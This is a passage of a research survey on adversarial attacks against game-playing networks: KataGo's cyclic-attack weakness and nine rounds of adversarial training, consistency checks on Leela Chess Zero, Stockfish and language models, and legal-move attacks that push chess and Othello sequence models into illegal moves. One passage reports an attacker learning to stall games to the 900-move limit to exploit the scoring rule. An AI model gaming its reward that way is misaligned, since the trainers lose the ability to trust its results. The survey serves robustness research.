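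Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too. The shape also occurs in normal games, where it is usually harmless, and the exact form of the superko rule almost never affects the best move. When Wu changed the rule in the network's input, the predictions for these positions stayed the same. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule here because it so rarely matters. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

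The attacker's starting point probably helped it find this trick. It started from an early version of the cyclic attacker, before its play had settled on rings, while the other attackers in the table started from the finished version. An attacker tends to keep using the first weakness that wins, so there may be other weaknesses that nobody has found.

At one stage during training, the attacker learned to prolong games to the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%. They disappeared only when the researchers penalized them more than the heaviest possible defeat.

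### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training used fixed positions, and Wu wanted to keep the program's general strength. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength, and made the program play the attacker itself. They started with the undefended KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated these steps nine times:

1. Train the defender with 82% of its games against itself and 18% against the latest attacker, whose weights stay fixed. Stop when the defender's results no longer improve.
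2. Freeze the defender, and train the attacker against it until the attacker wins most games or uses up its budget.

In the first round, the defender's results levelled off after 14 GPU-days of training, compared with the 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original attacker. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker when it used 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier attackers, whose games were still in its training data. But the defenders rarely won every game, even though these attackers play weak Go.

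The table shows how the final defender did against opponents that it had not trained against.

| Opponent | Defender's visits | Opponent's wins | Opponent's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New attacker, started from the early version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New attacker, started from the early version | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
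| New attacker, started from the original cyclic attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Undefended KataGo of 2022 | 4,096 (both sides) | 66% | 77% |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest test, because that attacker played no part in the nine rounds. It still found a cyclic attack, in which it leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while the ring forms. It won most of its games when the defender used 512 visits, but nearly always lost at 4,096, and more training did not help. The original attacker had improved rapidly against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore protected against a new attack trained with little compute, but only when the defender searched deeply.

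The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the network it had started from. Robust image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on unaltered images, but the defender's decline may be partly due to how it was trained. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers used a single set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's normal training.

The ninth attacker beat the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, which had looked robust because the attackers trained against them had little success once the defenders used 16 visits or more. So the earlier attackers' training had probably stalled. Researchers testing image defences have often made the same mistake of treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

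None of the defended programs is robust by the human standard, since an amateur can avoid losing to any of these attacks by capturing the group inside the ring or by not offering the gift. Extra search doesn't correct the mistakes efficiently either, because every defended program needs more search to beat its strongest attacker than to beat a copy of itself.

### Replacing the convolutional network

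KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all use convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu's suggestion that the network counts a ring's liberties several times depends on this local processing. In a single transformer layer, every point can draw on information from every other point.

Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, and trained it only on games it played against itself. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the best human professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the same website, it also won two of three games against professionals. It lost its first game against Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner pattern that has long been difficult for Go programs. Li agreed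 to avoid the pattern in their second game, which the program won.

The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack played by hand. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. However, the transformer was trained with less than 3% of the computation used for the undefended KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

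A network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks has done better against the old attacker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes this network, called ResTNet. The version for the full-sized board has one convolutional block, then three groups, each with two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block. Its designers compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks, training both on a million games by strong human players.

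Both networks then played the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet. ResTNet was also stronger in ordinary play. It won 60.9% of its games against four older KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%.

This result is good evidence that the mixed design reads rings better, but weak evidence of robustness, because nobody retrained the attacker against ResTNet. The vision transformer also did well until the attacker adapted to it. ResTNet still made large errors in a second test, in which each network predicted who would own the points of the ring, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as KataGo's ownership output. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with ResTNet. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction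 of 0, meaning "undecided", has one of 1. ResTNet was therefore no more accurate on average than a network that always predicted 0.

### Why training on rings does not generalise

Since convolution alone does not explain the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. If both sides evaluate a capturable ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so their games do not expose the mistake.

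This explains how the weakness arose better than why it persists. In the nine-round experiment, the defender played almost a fifth of its games against an opponent that built rings, yet it still lost to new kinds of ring. The attackers differed mainly in the size and position of their rings and in the stones inside them. A person barely notices these differences and defends the same way each time.

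Wu gives a fuller account in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Networks learn rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. For example, if the opponent holds at least two of the four corner points around an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning that it will not protect the group. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that look false, because its stones are also connected the other way around the loop. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. People find it odd at first but soon understand it.

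Capturing races, in which two groups surround each other and each tries to capture the other first, are much more varied. The result depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, the sizes of their eyes and whether other groups are involved. Self-play covers ordinary races fairly well, but the network does not generalize well enough from them to races that involve a ring.

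Suppose a race has ten such features with three possible values each, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. A network that evaluates 95% of them correctly still gets about 3,000 wrong, and an attacker needs only one that it can reach reliably. Wu says KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but that the research problem is "still unsolved".

Wu's account fits the experiments best. It explains why each defender quickly learned to beat one attacker and then lost to a slightly different one, and why changing the network's design did not remove the weakness. It does not explain why people generalise from a few examples and networks do not. A more direct test would be to train a network on all but a few kinds of ring and measure its errors on the kinds left out.

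### Making the policy and value agree

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) addresses a different weakness of AlphaZero, whose policy and value outputs can disagree. For example, the policy might give move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.1, while the value output gives the player a 20% chance of winning after A and 70% after B. Search hides the problem because it evaluates the positions after both moves and shifts its visits to B. Grupen identified such failures and extended AlphaZero to make the two outputs agree, using uncertainty-aware value estimates and better exploration during training.

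This should help when one of the outputs is right. It would probably do little against the cyclic attack, because there the two outputs agree and are both wrong. KataGo's policy gives little probability to the move that would save the ring, and its value output shows KataGo winning easily.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test a larger type of network that KataGo introduced the same month, because their software did not support it. Volunteers have kept contributing self-play games, and KataGo's training site lists more than 95 million. In April 2026 the project began generating new games with a still larger network, trained with the help of the company ZhiziGo. The site lists it as the strongest network with a reliable rating. Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they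 do not measure resistance to an attacker.

KataGo has also begun to move away from purely convolutional networks. In May 2026, its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers. Later that year, KataGo released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often.

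Given ResTNet's results, the new networks may well evaluate rings better. But the vision transformer also lost to a retrained attacker, so the new design alone is unlikely to make them safe. Nobody appears to have published a test that retrains an attacker against the new networks.

In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any person. In a 2026 match, the world's best player received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly even, and won two of the three games (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

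### Comparison with adversarial training on images

In both image classification and Go, training against an attack protected a network much better against that attack than against new ones. Early image networks trained on one-step attacks failed against multi-step ones. Similarly, after training against the cyclic attack, KataGo beat the old attacker but lost to a retrained one.

Training image classifiers against PGD was more successful, and later attacks hardly reduced the accuracy it achieved. One likely reason is that PGD needs little enough computation to run on every batch of training images, while a new Go attacker can take hundreds or thousands of days of computation on one processor. The nine-round experiment therefore produced only nine new attackers, and training them took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The image attacker also has to stay within a small,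 fixed distance of a real picture, while the Go attacker can steer the game toward any position the rules allow.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for attacks that need less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest training a population of different players instead of one that plays itself, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The last idea would remove an advantage that every attacker in these experiments had, a victim that stayed the same throughout millions of training steps or changed only when the researchers replaced it.

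## Testing chess programs with positions that should score the same, 2021 to 2026

Lan and colleagues relied on an examiner to confirm that an altered Go position still had the same right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests chess programs without an examiner, by comparing their scores for positions that must have the same value under the rules. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

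### How a consistency check works

A consistency check has two conditions. P describes how some inputs are related, and Q describes how their right answers must then be related. A program f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

People must be able to verify both conditions. In chess, P might be that x₂ is x₁ with the board rotated, and Q that the two scores are nearly equal. Q can also be an inequality. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Software engineers have used such tests since 1998 and call the method metamorphic testing.

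The gap between two scores gives a minimum for the error. If both positions have the true value V and the program scores them a and b, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − V| + |b − V|

so at least one score is wrong by half the gap or more. If the scores are 0.7 and −0.1, one of them is off by at least 0.4.

Passing the checks does not prove that a program's scores are right, since a program that scored every position as a draw would pass them all. A failed check does not show which score is wrong. If the program scored the original position wrongly and the altered one correctly, the altered position is not an adversarial example.

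### Four checks for chess

Fluri and colleagues used scores from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. They ran four checks:

- *Forced move*: the player has only one legal move. Playing it cannot change who is winning, so the score should keep its size and change its sign, because it is now the opponent's turn.
- *Board symmetry*: rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score. There are three rotations and four reflections. This check requires a position without pawns, which move in only one direction, and without the right to castle (a joint move of the king and a rook from their starting squares).
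- *Swapping sides*: White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, with the board flipped to match, and the turn passes to the other colour. The score for the player to move should stay the same. This check works for any position.
- *Recommended move*: the program plays the move it considers best. If the move really is best, the value should hardly change. Small differences are normal here, because the result becomes more certain as the game goes on.

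Suppose it is White's turn, and the only pieces are a white king on b6, a white rook on h1 and a black king on b8. The table shows what happens when the board rotates a quarter turn clockwise.

| | Original board | Rotated board |
|---|---|---|
| White king | b6 | f7 |
| White rook | h1 | a1 |
| Black king | b8 | h7 |
| White's winning move | rook to h8, checkmate | rook to h1, checkmate |

Rotating a chess position without pawns by a half turn doesn't change its value, because every move on the original board has a counterpart on the rotated one. This is true even of positions too complicated for anyone to solve. It isn't true of positions with pawns, because pawns move in only one direction. A white pawn on e7 is one step from becoming a queen, but a half turn moves it to d2, where a white pawn starts the game.

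### Rare but large errors in Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues ran the checks on Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play. Three of the checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. The board symmetry check used 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces and no pawns. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than a given amount.

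| Check | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapping sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large gaps were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). A symmetry changed the player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and then lowered its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

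The rows are not directly comparable. For board symmetry, Fluri and colleagues compared several altered boards with each original and recorded the largest gap, so each position had several chances to fail. Randomly placed pieces are also unlike anything in a normal game. AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected Go boards, but AlphaZero, whose design Leela follows, was not trained this way for chess, where most positions lack these symmetries. The failure rate for swapping sides is probably low because AlphaZero-style programs encode the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so both versions give the network almost the same input.

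### The effect of more search

Search removes most of the large errors. On the recommended-move check, the share of positions with a gap above 0.5 fell from 3.2% with a single visit to 0.03% with 400 visits. Raising the visits from 400 to 3,200 reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap.

Fluri and colleagues call this improvement slow. Failures fell by a roughly constant factor each time the search doubled. If that trend continued, cutting failures by another factor of ten would take about 12 times as much search for gaps above 0.25, and about 80 times as much for gaps above 0.05.

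Failures under board symmetry may fall more slowly as search increases. The share of positions with a gap above 0.5 was 0.09% at 400 visits and 0.05% in a smaller random sample at 1,600 visits. Quadrupling the search therefore cut the rate by less than half, though the two samples may not be exactly comparable.

### Breeding positions that fool the program

Random sampling measures how often a program fails on a certain kind of position. It is not an attack, because nothing steers the search towards failures. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which works like this:

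1. Create 1,000 random pawnless boards. Score each board and its half-turn rotation, and record the gap.
2. Select boards with large gaps, pair them at random and exchange pieces between them. For example, one board might give up both sides' knights in return for both sides' bishops on the other.
3. Make a small random change to each new board, such as moving a piece to an empty square or changing whose turn it is.
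4. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new boards, until the program has scored 50,000 positions.

The algorithm needs only the scores that Leela reports after its search, so it is a black-box attack. The results are for Leela with 1,600 visits.

| Method | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
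| Genetic algorithm, three runs | 8.5–8.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times more failures. That figure matches the first run's result for gaps above 0.75, but random sampling found only about five such positions, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The ratio for gaps above 0.5 is based on more positions and was at least four in every run. The algorithm builds later boards from earlier ones, though, so many of the failures may be variants of a few.

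This appears to be the closest published chess equivalent of the attack by Lan and colleagues, but it builds artificial positions from scratch instead of making a small change to a real game. It therefore gives little evidence of how often an opponent could exploit such errors.

### The dispute over Stockfish

Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, uses a form of alpha-beta search and a small, fast network. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) ran similar checks on it with more than 40,000 positions. They added a check that replaced a piece with a stronger one, which should never lower its owner's score. Stockfish 15 failed some tests of every kind.

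Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Méndez and colleagues counted a difference between two scores x and y only if it was large both in centipawns and relative to the scores themselves, as measured by

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

Scores of 50 and 150 centipawns differ by 100, a relative gap of 0.5. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 also differ by 100, but the relative gap is about 0.05, and the same player is winning easily at either score.

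Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced the results. When they swapped the sides, the scores in about 10% of pairs differed by more than 100 centipawns and by a relative gap above 0.5. But they objected that many of the positions were random placements, endgames or checkmate puzzles, and that Stockfish had looked only ten half-moves ahead (five by each player). All four strong players they interviewed said this depth was too low for any use.

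On the original positions, searching deeper, to 15 or 20 half-moves, raised the failure rate for swapped sides by about seven percentage points. Keeping only the positions from real games cut the 10% failure rate to about 1% at the original depth. With both changes, failures became rare. On 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess, searched to a depth of 20, reflecting the board from left to right almost never produced a gap between the two scores that exceeded both 30 centipawns and the relative limit.

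Some real positions still failed at particular depths. In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead at depth 20. With the sides swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead instead of 0.66. The scores had agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, and they agreed again from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues searched 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each. For every position, they found a depth after which the scores kept agreeing, although a deeper search could in principle make them differ again.

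Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which Stockfish searches moves. Alpha-beta search skips continuations that cannot beat one it has already found, so the order affects which continuations it examines. Reflecting the board changes that order. When Martin and colleagues made Stockfish use matching orders at depth 10, more than 95% of the differences disappeared for random positions and about two-thirds for Lichess positions. At depth 20, matching the order completely removed only 5% to 10% of the differences, but it reduced about half to less than 0.4 pawns.

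Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is "not a bug, but a feature" of how such programs search. At least one score in each pair is still wrong, but an error that disappears with slightly more search matters little to someone analysing a game. Their explanation applies less well to Leela, whose network can score a rotated board differently before any search begins.

Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish too, and their results also point to the amount of search. They compared its network with an older, handwritten formula for scoring positions. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions per search with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. After swapping sides, 0.9% of pairs had a gap above 0.5 with the network and 0.2% with the formula. When the formula also got only 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 1.0%. (These rates are not comparable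 with Leela's, because Stockfish reports near-certain wins and losses much more readily.)

### Right answers that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined why one of Leela's networks makes particular errors when run without search. They passed the values from each layer directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move, but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one.

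The dataset contains 8,648 puzzles of this kind, and 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. Shifting the network's internal values away from its preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. This is good evidence that the preference causes many of these errors, but not that it causes the failures when the board is rotated. Nobody appears to have studied those failures this way.

In 97% of the puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy's move. Comparing the two outputs would therefore have revealed a contradiction, even to someone who didn't know the solution. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) defines a measure of such contradictions for any AlphaZero-style network. It also proposes two changes to AlphaZero, which reduced the contradictions by up to 76% across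 several games and the value output's errors on unfamiliar positions by up to 50%.

Sandmann and colleagues also altered positions, usually by one piece, so that the network's output changed a lot but a weaker network's hardly did. This resembles an attack, but they did it to find out which squares the network relies on. The altered piece may also have changed the best move.

### Language models and rotated boards

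In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six general-purpose language models, using 500 pairs of positions for each check. The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and returned a score in centipawns. A pair counted as consistent if its scores differed from what the symmetry required by no more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Refusals and failed calls counted against the model.

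| Model | Half-turn rotation | Left-right reflection | Swapping sides | Same position described in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |

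All six models did very badly on rotated boards, often because they misread the position. Together, they gave no score for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. Most of these answers wrongly labelled the position illegal, and 818 of them gave one side more than one king. The text describing a position normally begins with Black's home row and ends with White's. A half turn reverses this order, so the models may depend on the usual layout.

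One example with swapped sides shows the difference between consistency and accuracy. Stockfish scored the original position at −447, a large advantage for Black, and the swapped one at +425. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 both times, which is accurate for the first position and badly wrong for the second. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which is perfectly consistent but much too close to zero.

In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the two positions were only approximately equal, because a player could still castle in the original but not in the rotated one. Hu and colleagues kept these pairs only if Stockfish's two scores were within 80 centipawns of each other. These pairs cannot explain the models' low consistency, because the other 277 are exactly equal under the rules. Even the best model was consistent on only 53 of the 500 pairs, so it must have failed on at least 224 of those 277.

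The positions may explain part of the failure. Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns, so they look nothing like published games. Like Leela's random positions, they were not chosen by an attack, and a search for the worst cases would probably have found larger errors. Five of the six models also answered without first writing out their reasoning, which may have hurt their results.

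Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, likewise argues that language models trained on chess rely largely on familiar patterns. Tang trained a small model, with 25 million adjustable weights, solely to match positions with best moves. On puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, it found the right move in 82% of positions, compared with 28% for a chess-trained model more than 100 times its size. A version trained on positions from computer games instead of puzzles scored 2%, but it learned from about 1/240 as many positions, so the kind of position may not be the main reason for its lower score.

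### Newer programs

Leela has changed considerably since the 2023 tests. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design that added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Nobody appears to have repeated the checks on the new design. Leela's consistency may not have improved as much as its play, since Stockfish's handwritten formula passed more checks than Stockfish's network when both versions played equally well.

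Stronger language models have also replaced the six that Hu and colleagues tested. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on Go problems about whether a group of stones can survive. They included rotated, reflected and colour-swapped boards to check whether the models were relying on memorised positions. Go suits such checks better than chess because it has no pawns or castling, so every position can be rotated. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right first move in 80% of easy problems when choosing from four candidates, but in only 19% of the hardest problems tested when it had to find the move itself.

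## Legal move sequences that make a network break the rules, 2024 to 2026

Some networks learn a board game by predicting the next move in written lists of moves, such as "D3 C5 F6", without being given the board or the rules. An attacker can play only legal moves against such a network and try to provoke an illegal reply. Any program that implements the rules can determine with certainty whether the reply is legal, whereas Lan and colleagues needed an examiner and human judges to establish that a Go program had made a mistake.

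### Networks that reconstruct the board

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using chess move lists to test whether a network keeps track of a board it is never shown. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) then trained a network called OthelloGPT on Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time when it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 5.17% of the time when it was trained on about 140,000 championship games.

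Li and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT computes where the discs are by using probes, small separate classifiers that predict what is on each square from the values in one of the network's layers. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

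An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the internal values until the probe read a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to those legal on the edited board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg made such edits with almost no errors in the predicted moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that such edits also work in networks trained on several versions of the rules.

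Karvonen did the same in chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), using a network trained on 16 million human games. When the network was about to move a piece, Karvonen deleted that piece from the network's internal board but left the list of moves unchanged. The share of moves that were legal on the edited board rose from 41% to 92%. The internal board clearly influences the output in these networks.

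### Detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that a low error rate can be misleading. The variant has seven columns of 1,000 spaces, and play continues until every space is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picked one at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

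Vafa and colleagues tested OthelloGPT on pairs of move lists that lead to the same Othello board. The same moves are legal after both lists, so the network should accept the same continuations. The version trained on random games passed this test 98% of the time, while the version trained on championship games almost never passed.

Each network then played out whole games, with some of its moves replaced by "detours". A random detour is any legal move, and an adversarial detour is the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal with adversarial detours.

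| Moves replaced | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 70% | 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |

When 1% of moves are replaced, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one detour. Since 30% of games played at that rate went wrong, a single detour was probably enough to cause an error in most of the games that had one. The championship network had made no errors without detours, presumably because its own moves kept it in familiar positions.

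Random detours did about as much damage as adversarial ones. Choosing the least likely move leads to positions unfamiliar to the network, but the method does not search for moves that cause errors. The other network's good results are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a stronger attack.

### Searching for an illegal reply

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, designed such an attack for chess. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move m(s) is legal after every legal list of moves s that has a legal continuation:

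m(s) ∈ W(s)

where W(s) is the set of legal next moves. A single counterexample proves that a network is not sound.

The attacker plays White and always makes legal moves. The network plays Black and always chooses its most likely move. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's move:

- *Illegal-reply attack*: for each legal move, find the illegal reply to which the network gives the highest probability. Play the move for which that probability is highest.
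- *Probe attack*: play the move after which a probe's reading of the board is most wrong.
- *Least likely move*: play the legal move with the lowest probability, as in Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours.
- *Random move*: a baseline.
- *Most likely move*: a second baseline, in which the network in effect plays both sides but has White's illegal moves corrected.

Suppose White has five legal moves, with these invented numbers:

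| White's move | Network's probability for it | Most likely illegal reply | Most likely legal reply | Probe's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

The illegal-reply attack plays B, the probe attack D, the least-likely-move attack E, and the most-likely-move baseline A. After B, the network still ranks its legal reply above the illegal one, 0.40 to 0.35, so the game continues. Move C would have succeeded immediately, because the network ranks an illegal reply first after it. The illegal-reply attack can miss an immediate success and never plans more than one move ahead, so its success rates understate what a better attacker could do.

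The attack needs only the network's output probabilities, which is gray-box access. White seldom has more than a few dozen legal moves, so the attacker can try them all without the gradients that attacks on text often need to rank options. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, a game averaged about 29 seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Success rates

Balogh and Jelasity trained networks with 86 million weights on six sets of games. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games between Stockfish and programs of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They trained four networks on each set, using different methods, and attacked each network from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games.

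None of the 24 networks was sound. The table shows the attacks' success rates against three networks trained in the usual way, by predicting the next entry in the list.

| | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in ordinary test games | 96.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Illegal-reply attack | 99.6% | 97.2% | about 39% |
| Probe attack | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% |
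| Least likely move | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Random move | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Most likely move | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% |

The second network almost never broke the rules on ordinary moves, but the strongest attack made it do so in 97% of games. The least-likely-move attack did worse than random play against it. Adding up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of taking the highest, raised the illegal-reply attack's success rate against the network trained on human games from 39% to 48%.

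These rates include games in which the network wrongly declared the game over. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-reply attack provoked an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. Both break the rules, but false endings are less clearly mistakes in the network trained on Lichess games, because about 70% of its training games stopped early, usually when a player resigned. False endings made up about three-quarters of the most-likely-move baseline's successes against this network, and they may simply reflect how people play.

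A second training method taught the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. These networks generally kept making legal moves for longer, but many failed once a game became longer than any in their training data, which stopped at 150 moves. As a result, even random moves eventually led the Lichess version to make an illegal move in 91% of games. These failures may have little to do with chess, because the networks attach a learned marker to each place in the list of moves, and training never used the markers for later places. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiments with a network design that handles a move's place in the list differently, and some of those networks could still make legal moves beyond that length. Overall, the attacks worked at least as well against this design.

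### Familiar openings hide the errors

When Balogh and Jelasity started from openings of random legal moves, the illegal-reply attack became far more successful against the network trained on human games. Without these openings, that network seems much more robust than the others, but it mostly predicts sensible moves, which lead to positions like those it learned from.

| Opening | Illegal-reply attack | Random move |
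|---|---|---|
| From the training games | about 39% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) found a similar weakness without attacking the networks. They trained networks to write out the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights. Their largest networks got every detail right in 99.95% to 99.99% of positions from human games, but in only 96.6% to 99.0% of positions from random games of the same lengths. In longer random games, accuracy ranged from about 61% to 80%. The networks had learned only from human games, so they evidently relied partly on patterns in how people play.

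### Whether the internal board guides the output

If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, corrupting that board should produce illegal moves. The probe attack corrupted the probe's reading, but it was often less effective than random play at producing illegal moves. When it did produce them, the corrupted reading seldom explained them. In the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves the attack provoked would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe.

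For the same set of games, training the network and the probe together made the probe almost perfectly accurate, but the illegal-reply attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of these networks.

Balogh and Jelasity tested a different layer from those Karvonen focused on, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, which is one simple step away from the move probabilities. If a network uses its board to work out which moves are legal, it must do most of that work earlier. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in one network and layer 12 of 16 in another, and Karvonen changed the output by editing the network's internal values directly. The probe attack therefore shows only that the board information left in the last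 layer has little effect. A probe attack on the middle layers would better test whether the network ignores its board there.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that the gradients for the board and for the next move are almost perpendicular in the last layer. This adds little, because two random vectors of 768 values are nearly perpendicular too.

### How OthelloGPT represents illegal moves

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether an illegal move can be detected inside the network. They used the version of OthelloGPT trained on random games and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the other player.

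This network also makes illegal moves sometimes. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. This is a looser test than Vafa and colleagues' detours, because sampling sometimes picks a move to which the network gives a low probability.

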